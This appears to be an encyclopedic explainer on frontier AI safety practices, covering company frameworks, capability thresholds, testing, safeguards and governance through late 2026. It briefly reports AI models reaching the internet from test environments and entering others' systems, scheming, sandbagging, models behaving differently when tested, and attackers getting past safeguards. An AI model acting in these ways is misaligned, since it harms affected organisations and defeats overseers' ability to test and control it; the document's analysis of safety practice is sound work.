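# Industry-wide best practices for frontier AI safety and how they are documented and shared with the public

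## What is a best practice for frontier AI safety?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A best practice for frontier AI safety is a way of working that informed people recommend to every frontier developer, whether or not any rule requires it. Examples include testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and protecting its files from theft. Developers, governments and outside researchers began writing these practices down in earnest in 2023. By the end of 2026, they had produced a large, somewhat disorganized body of company policies, industry guidance, public pledges and some law.

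The models that count as frontier AI change over time. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a UK government guide for an international summit that November, defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that qualified then is far behind now. Officials wrote the guide for a very small number of companies and expected less of firms working at lower levels of risk.

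The practices concern severe risks, not everyday faults such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that frontier developers fund, lists the main ones: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour. The worry about autonomy, often called "loss of control", is that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser) might do things its operators never intended and cannot easily stop. Small instances have already happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing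 incidents.

### Testing a model for one danger

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a new model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the terms used in frontier AI safety come up in answering that question.

Some of the testers will do red-teaming, which means they act as attackers and try to get harmful answers from the model. Their work may inform a capability assessment, which tests whether the model has reached a capability threshold. This threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and ideally the developer sets it in advance. For example, a developer might set it at the ability to give a novice serious help in producing a known pathogen.

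A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, using software to monitor conversations for signs of weapons development, and protecting the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train it to stop refusing.

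The developer's safety framework is its published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. It sets out the developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards. The developer reports the test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a particular model and that some companies call a model card.

In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their internal tests could not rule out that a new model might help people create biological weapons. None had shown that its model *would* provide such help, but as a precaution all three tightened security, put controls on deployment and monitored use in real time. They reported this in their system cards.

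### Policy, practice, commitment, standard, law

That biological test can have five kinds of standing, which differ in who backs the test and what happens to a company that skips it. People often confuse them, sometimes to a company's advantage.

A best practice may be one company's policy. If a developer's safety framework requires a test, the requirement binds only that developer, which can rewrite the framework. A competitor with a weaker framework, or none, can test less without breaking a commitment. Bengio and colleagues report that at least twelve companies had published or announced such frameworks by November 2025, and that these varied in scope and detail.

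A safety test becomes a best practice when people who know the field recommend it to all frontier developers. British officials did something close to this in 2023, when they listed nine processes, including model evaluation and red-teaming, but stressed that they were mandating none of them and that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. The Frontier Model Forum has since published more detailed work on biological safety. Its *Publications* page lists a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations from December 2024, a brief on how to report their results from March 2025 and another on biosafety thresholds from May 2025. The titles use words like "early", "preliminary" and "emerging", and those words are best taken literally. Much of what people call best practice in this field is still emerging practice, which looks promising and is gaining support but has little evidence behind it yet.

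A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, usually to a government, that carries no legal penalty of its own. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to monitor their models during training and deployment for risks including biosecurity. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that dropped its biological tests would therefore face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine under the accord.

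A standard is a precise requirement, adopted by a recognised body, against which someone can check conduct. A standard for the biological test would have to specify which tasks the testers set, how hard they try to break the model's refusals, and how much help from the model is too much. The British officials described the goal as a threshold specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. They also doubted that a set of predefined tests could yet catch every risk reliably. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to those levels. A standard for this test is therefore still mostly undeveloped. In December 2026 the accord's signatories were still stressing the need to develop standards for auditing their internal safeguards, according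 to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

Lastly, a practice may count as a best practice because the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places obligations on the developers of the most powerful models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* says these cover safety testing and incident reporting. A developer that offers such a model in Europe without doing the required safety tests risks a legal penalty as well as damage to its reputation. By contrast, under a US federal order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies may give the government their most powerful models to test for up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as creating mandatory licensing or preclearance.

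The same test can be a legal requirement, a voluntary commitment and a company policy at once. A developer that signed the accord and sells in Europe, for example, may be legally required to do roughly what it has also promised Trump and written into its own framework. Official wording doesn't reliably show which category a practice belongs to. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement that the signatories will have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, but standards that each company sets for itself are company policies. The accord's new deadlines are still voluntary commitments, although LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them binding, then adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

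### Who writes the practices

Developers write most of the source material because they run most of the tests and hold the results. Their shared guidance comes largely from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports. To join, a company must publicly disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, and must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment, according to the Forum's *Membership* page.

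Two government institutes matter most for frontier AI safety practices. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes research on their risks. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) presented plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026, the year Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its tasks include developing best practices, helping industry write voluntary standards, and evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under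 voluntary agreements with their developers.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research.

Independent evaluators are organisations, separate from government and AI companies, that examine models or a company's safety work. METR, a research non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, is among the best known. These examinations are called third-party assessments, and they usually depend on the developer agreeing to grant access.

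Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, turn settled practice into precise text that their members formally adopt. They tend to work slowly, which is less suitable for AI models than for products such as bolts. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning their own body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves.

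### Who needs to read them

A developer could follow every recommended practice without making any of it public. Publishing can help other people make their own decisions, and they each need different information from the documents.

A legislator deciding whether voluntary commitments are enough needs to compare how high companies set their thresholds for biological risk, what each company does when a model crosses its threshold, and who checks. The British government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the 2023 summit partly so that outsiders could make such comparisons. The comparisons are still hard to make, and Bengio and colleagues note that many frameworks never explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the harm they might cause.

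Researchers need to know how a model was tested. A biologist can do little with the statement that a model stayed below the threshold without knowing what the testers asked, how many attempts they made, and whether they had first switched off the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that published evaluation reports leave out such details, which makes them hard to interpret. Without these details, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, find its flaws or improve on it, so the practice is unlikely to get much better.

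Most people will never read a system card, and they shouldn't have to. They need a short, honest account of what could go wrong, what the company did about it, and whether anyone without a stake in the product examined it. The Associated Press draws a comparison with cars, which federal researchers crash into walls before analysing the data and sharing it with the public. CAISI's published assessments were the nearest American equivalent for AI, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

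### Main events, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- 27 October 2023: The UK government publishes its list of nine emerging safety processes.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, developers promise governments that they will publish safety frameworks.
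- 31 July 2024: The Forum publishes its first best practices for safety evaluations.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces an information-sharing agreement.
- June 2025: The US government announces that its AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- November 2025: Bengio and colleagues count at least twelve companies with safety frameworks.
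- April 2026: Anthropic limits the release of its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary government testing before release.
- Late September 2026: News emerges of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 30 November 2026: UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for global cooperation on governing AI.
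- 3 December 2026: The accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by 31 December.
- Early December 2026: Developers sign the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

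## How is it decided that a practice is a good one?

People usually call a frontier safety practice "best" on one of four grounds: experts recommend it, several companies already follow it, an older high-risk industry does something similar, or someone has measured that it reduces harm. The last ground is the most convincing but also the rarest, so most current practices are justified by the other three.

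### Expert agreement

The best-known survey of expert opinion dates from spring 2023, a few months before any company published a safety framework. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, wrote 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do and asked experts how far they agreed. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and the researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs. They invited 92 experts from these companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May. About half of those 51 worked at the labs.

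Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement. These were the five practices with the most support and the five with the least:

| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 |
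| Restrict who can use powerful models, and how | 1.8 |
| Commission external red teams | 1.8 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notify people whom the model will affect badly | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment | 0.7 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 |

All but one of the 50 practices had majority support. The exception was notifying other labs, which about 42% of those who answered supported.

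That much agreement is a little suspicious. The top statement asks labs to take "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks", and few people would be likely to object to that. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording pushed the ratings up. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds a statement for someone who rated all 50. The experts agreed on the practices they were shown, but seldom on what was missing. They suggested another 50 practices, and only two of those came from more than one person.

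The sample also leaned towards people the researchers already knew of, and they acknowledge that future surveys should include experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for tracking risks that many older industries use. Schuett and colleagues think many hadn't heard of it. Lab staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36), which is encouraging because the labs would bear the costs. But the researchers had taken some of the statements from what labs already did or planned, so lab staff were partly endorsing their own practices.

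Most of the leading items have since become routine. Developers commonly test for dangerous capabilities before release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing the results in a model card or system card as common practice. System cards weren't among the 50 statements, but one respondent suggested them. All twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include safeguards on deployed models. Red-teaming was already common at the three leading labs in 2023. Third-party audits have taken longer. OpenAI had announced plans for them by the time of the survey, but the signatories of the White House accord didn't agree to hire external auditors until December 2026.

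Experts rated notifying a government before deployment low, at 0.9 overall and only 0.5 among lab staff, although the gap between groups was not statistically significant. But Trump's June 2026 order goes further and asks for voluntary testing, not just notice. The experts' 2023 ratings were a fair guide to what companies would adopt, but a poor guide to what a government would ask for.

A later survey came closer to asking whether the practices work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. Only 8% of the respondents came from industry. The share who thought a measure would be effective varied by risk: 70–91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information, 70–86%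 for pre-deployment risk assessments, and 62–87% for pre-deployment third-party audits.

Two of the 2023 favourites therefore did well again with a different group of people. This is only modest support for them, because Uuk and colleagues took some of their measures from the earlier survey. Their respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it, advantages that a voluntary practice usually lacks.

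### Adoption by several companies

Another way to find good practices is to look at what companies say they do. METR collects the published frameworks, sets matching passages side by side and counts how many contain each element. Nine of the twelve, for example, have capability thresholds. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, summarises what governments and researchers, as well as companies, think a framework should contain. It sorts the practices into identifying and assessing risk, mitigating it, and governance. It describes them all as "emerging" and offers the summary as a starting point for discussion.

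The Frontier Model Forum relies on both adoption and expert opinion, which it gathers through interviews and workshops with safety staff at its member companies. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that researchers have "little scientific consensus" to draw on.

Adoption is good evidence that a practice is feasible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that once one company publishes detailed thresholds, its rivals can't easily claim that doing so is impractical. Adoption is much weaker evidence that the practice works, because the companies didn't reach it independently. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, thirteen more developers promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, and they could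 copy those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. More than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The common elements that METR counts therefore derive partly from its own proposal.

Future agreement among developers may be even weaker evidence that a practice is good. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both call for developers to define thresholds, so a company that adds them now may simply be following the rules.

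Counting the companies that follow a practice also hides differences in how they follow it. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Google DeepMind's if its help would add to the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could meet one threshold and not the other, but both companies are counted as having a capability threshold.

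Companies can also copy each other's weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company considers only the risk its model adds to that of models already on the market, one careless release makes it easier for all of them to justify riskier models. If a company kept to a practice even when that delayed a profitable product, this would be better evidence that the practice is good than another framework with the same headings.

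### Borrowing from older industries

Some researchers think AI companies should start from the methods of aviation and nuclear power, which have managed deadly risks for decades. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, set out in detail how this could work. They noticed that AI companies rarely drew on the risk-management literature and had left out one of its basic steps, deciding how much risk is too much.

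A risk tolerance is the limit on how much risk is acceptable. Ideally, it combines how likely a harm is in a given period with how severe it would be. The US aviation regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. No regulator has set such a limit for frontier AI, so developers set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and outsiders can't tell what it is.

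Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into two kinds of indicator that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users get past the model's refusals. The developer sets thresholds for these in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

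In one invented example, a developer will accept no more than a 1% chance per year that its model causes $500 million in economic damage, an average of $5 million a year. Its new model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, so the developer needs level 3 on a scale of protection against theft of the model. If the model gets better at hacking and the tolerance stays the same, the developer needs stronger protection. If it can't reach the required level, it must pause development until it can.

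It is hard to know that 60% is the right score. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking an attack into steps and estimating the odds of each. A panel of experts might say, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chances of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. The numbers still come from expert opinion, although on a much narrower question than in the 2023 survey. Campos and colleagues admit that current methods can't rigorously show that such thresholds keep risk below the tolerance. Companies have been slow to try, and all twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

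Older industries, however, had accidents to learn from. Aviation engineers can estimate how often a part will fail because many planes have flown and some have crashed. Karnofsky (2024) adds in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that those industries have narrower questions to answer. Risk assessment at nuclear plants concentrates on events that could damage the reactor core, and drug trials measure effects that researchers define beforehand. Concerns about AI range from propaganda to biological weapons, and there are no case studies or accident statistics for the worst of them. Developers have since started a record by disclosing testing incidents, but there are far too few to calculate failure rates.

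Stelling and colleagues accept that AI is different and conclude that it needs more foresight than older industries did. Some harms could be irreversible, capabilities might improve suddenly, and a model might hide what it can do, so developers can't count on learning from accidents. These are good reasons to plan ahead, but the numbers needed to estimate the risks are still missing. A 1% estimate based on guesswork looks precise and could make a company overconfident.

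Borrowing practices from other industries works better for how a company is organised. An AI company doesn't need accident statistics to set up an audit team that reports to its board, or to appoint a risk officer who challenges release decisions but doesn't make them.

AI companies can also learn from general risk-management standards to explain their decisions. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five company frameworks with international standards of this kind. Under the standards, an organisation should explain why it chose a threshold and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm, which the companies often don't do. But the standards are abstract and predate general-purpose AI, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its own only every five years. Some companies also provide for incident reporting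 and outside stress-testing, which these standards rarely mention.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that some emerging practices may undermine established risk management. It separates these conflicts from questions on which the science is unsettled, and from cases where people agree on what to do but do it badly. More research would help with the unsettled science but would do little to fix poor implementation.

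### Evidence that a practice reduces harm

The best evidence for a practice would compare the harm that occurs with and without it. This is nearly impossible for the most severe risks, because catastrophes are rare and nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. Researchers usually measure something easier instead, such as how often a model misbehaves in a test.

Some training methods have evidence that they reduce risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1% using deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it acts. The developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the *International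 AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then behave differently, so the improvement may be smaller in everyday use than in tests.

There is more limited direct evidence for red-teaming, since a red team that breaks a model's safeguards has found a real weakness that the developer can try to fix. If the team finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. The 2026 report notes that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little time or access, and that results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they try and what tools the model can use. Capability tests have similar limits. A test no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top, and no test fully matches the conditions in which people will use the model.

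The case for third-party audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and capability thresholds rests mainly on judgement. There are sensible reasons to expect these practices to help, and several have a long history in other industries. But Uuk and colleagues measured only how effective experts thought such measures would be, and called for research into how effective the measures are in practice.

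The same goes for defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The 2026 report compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease. The argument is sound if the layers fail independently. But if the same trick gets past both a model's refusal training and the software that monitors its conversations, the second layer may add little protection.

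One way to bring all this evidence together is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Safety cases are widely used in other industries. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, say that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument robust for frontier AI. The open questions include how much to rely on capability tests and how to express confidence in each step.

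### Publish early or get it right first?

Karnofsky, a respondent to the 2023 survey, argues that companies shouldn't wait for better methods before committing to practices, even though the evidence is thin. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, as it did in other industries, and AI companies aren't going to pause their products for that long. He thinks the prospect of such a long wait weakens both the case for delaying AI until risk management matures and the case for delaying regulation until then.

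His alternative is for companies to develop safety practices the way they develop software. They would publish a rough version, use it, notice what goes wrong and revise it. He has in mind "if-then commitments", which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Early versions will be vague and poorly justified, but he suggests that critics pay less attention to this than to how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually answer them.

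The leading companies have done reasonably well on the first of those tests. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 of its framework, OpenAI on version 2 and Anthropic on version 2.2. That year several developers added sections on risks such as manipulation and misalignment, where a model's aims differ from those its developers intended. But Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of changes and its reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed its framework because it learned something or just lowered its standards.

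Software is also an imperfect comparison because users complain about a bad feature within days, whereas a company may not learn that its biological safeguards are too weak until a disaster years later. A company needs to know where a practice is failing to improve it, so Karnofsky's approach depends heavily on red teams, reports of near misses and outside reviewers.

A framework written as a rough draft can also become legally binding. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" used even for decisions as serious as pausing development. They conclude that current frameworks are better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them accountable.

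Campos and colleagues ask developers only to write down a risk tolerance now and justify it as well as they can, until regulators set one. Developers don't have to prove first that their thresholds are right. On this point Campos and colleagues have the better argument, because even a rough number would show when a company later decided to accept more risk, and the company could still revise it as Karnofsky recommends. The more likely obstacle is legal. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey, participants worried that what a lab disclosed about its risks could become evidence against it in court. Few company lawyers would want to publish a statement such as "we accept a 1% chance of this happening".

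## What do the agreed practices require a developer to do?

Most frontier developers now describe roughly the same sequence of work. They identify severe risks, set capability thresholds, test the model, add safeguards, decide whether to release it, and monitor it after release. The Frontier Model Forum sees growing agreement on this structure but significant variation in how companies carry it out.

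The sequence grew out of if-then commitments, which Anthropic used in its first framework in 2023, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The December 2025 count by METR covers nine elements, some much more common than others:

| Element | Companies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal and external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
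| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Fewer companies make promises that could stop a product, and the fewest promise to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. The lack of testing promises matters a lot because a company that tests carelessly will rarely discover that its model has reached a threshold.

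### Identify the risks

Developers start with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could contribute to a disaster. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers first choose broad areas of risk. They then work with specialists to write detailed scenarios, using historical data and projections of what models will be able to do. A biological scenario might involve a few science graduates who keep failing at laboratory work and ask a model what they are doing wrong. Testers would then assess how well the model can fix laboratory mistakes.

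A company also needs a rule for deciding which risks to include. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The requirement that a risk be measurable could keep a terrible danger off the list if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a second list of research topics for dangers that don't yet meet all five conditions. It includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and models that undermine their own safeguards.

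OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Companies also differ in which risks they cover. METR found that the most common were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models speed up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers. G42 covers only the first two. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere concentrates on more everyday harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

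The most surprising gap is hacking, which OpenAI tracks but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It omits hacking even though Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model in April because of its hacking ability. In February, the Frontier Model Forum had already published shared guidance in a technical report on managing advanced cyber risks.

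### Set the thresholds

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum typically use two thresholds, according to the Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). One is for what a model can do without safeguards, and the other is for the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In June 2025, the Forum published a separate report on classifying risks and setting thresholds for them.

In 2023 the UK government also suggested that companies leave a buffer by acting when a model reaches a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. A sudden jump in ability from one model to the next is then less likely to reach the dangerous level before the company is prepared.

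The three leading companies' thresholds for biological weapons also cover chemical ones, and Google DeepMind's covers radiological and nuclear weapons too:

| Company | Threshold | A model reaches it if it can... |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons | significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
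| Anthropic | Novel weapons | replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI | High | give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | Critical | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
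| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | give people with low to medium resources help that adds to expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

Anthropic's wording is from its July 2026 policy, OpenAI's is from its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's is from version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since at least August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. However, OpenAI was still applying its Critical threshold in September.

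On paper, a model should reach OpenAI's High threshold before the lower of Anthropic's thresholds. OpenAI asks only whether novices could create a known threat, while Anthropic asks whether they could also deploy it and whether the damage could be catastrophic. OpenAI sensibly uses 2021 as its baseline, so a company can't argue that its model adds nothing because last year's chatbots already give the same advice.

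The labels are hard to compare across companies. METR quotes Microsoft's framework, which has four levels from Low to Critical. If a model makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon, Microsoft rates the risk Critical, but OpenAI would probably call the same ability High. Microsoft describes someone with a science education as "medium-skilled", while Anthropic describes the same person as having a "basic" technical background.

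Companies haven't settled how precise a threshold should be. British officials wanted observers with the same evidence to agree on whether a model has passed one. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will show this. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and accepts that companies may disagree about what a good argument is. Fixed tests do go out of date quickly, but outsiders can check a test score much more easily than the strength of an argument.

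Anthropic has also had trouble defining its thresholds. It revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in April and July of that year. It admits that the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A more radical idea is to tie thresholds to general ability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit might catch dangers that nobody had thought to list, but a company couldn't tell from it which safeguards to build. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the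 gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### Test the model

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of capability assessment, of which a relative assessment usually takes the fewest resources. Testers compare a new model's scores with those of an earlier model the company already judged safe enough. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology, it is probably no more dangerous. This method works well for small models but much less well for a company's most capable model, which will usually outscore its predecessor.

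In a bottleneck assessment, specialists identify what stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory experience, and testers check whether the model can make up for it. If the model can't, the company has a reason to think the risk is low, provided the specialists identified the right obstacles.

A threat simulation is the most realistic kind of assessment. For a biological risk, novices might attempt a safe version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare how many succeed. Simulations take time and skilled staff, and one with too few participants can miss a real effect. The Forum suggests moving to more demanding assessments when simpler ones can't show that the risk is low, although companies often run several kinds at once.

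In all three, testers need to know whether a low score means the model lacks the ability, because the model may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. High scores can also mislead if the test questions were in the training data. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools.

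Companies disagree about how often to repeat the tests. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, because its teams were spending too much time running tests and too little improving them. That was reasonable, but AI now changes a lot in six months.

The biggest unsettled problem is what a developer should do when a test result is unclear. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't prove that it has. *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a model that can use a computer, describes one of the precautionary decisions made in 2025. OpenAI applied its High safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

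Unclear results are becoming more common. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the automated-research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like.

### Add safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five kinds. Developers can limit the knowledge a model contains, train it to refuse harmful requests, use software to detect and block harmful conversations, restrict who can use which abilities, or help governments and other organisations defend themselves.

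Each of these methods has weaknesses. Removing dangerous biology from the training data also removes knowledge that helps people design vaccines, and a model may use harmless material to work out what was removed. Developers can try to make a trained model "unlearn" a subject, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed this. They also report that in 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

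Developers combine several safeguards and, ideally, test them both separately and together. Testing each safeguard separately shows which ones are weak, while testing them together can expose problems that appear only when they interact.

Anthropic and OpenAI have broadly similar requirements at the lower biological threshold. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (software that screens conversations for dangerous content), access controls, red-teaming, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI requires strong security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. Google DeepMind's framework also provides for weight security and deployment safeguards, according to METR.

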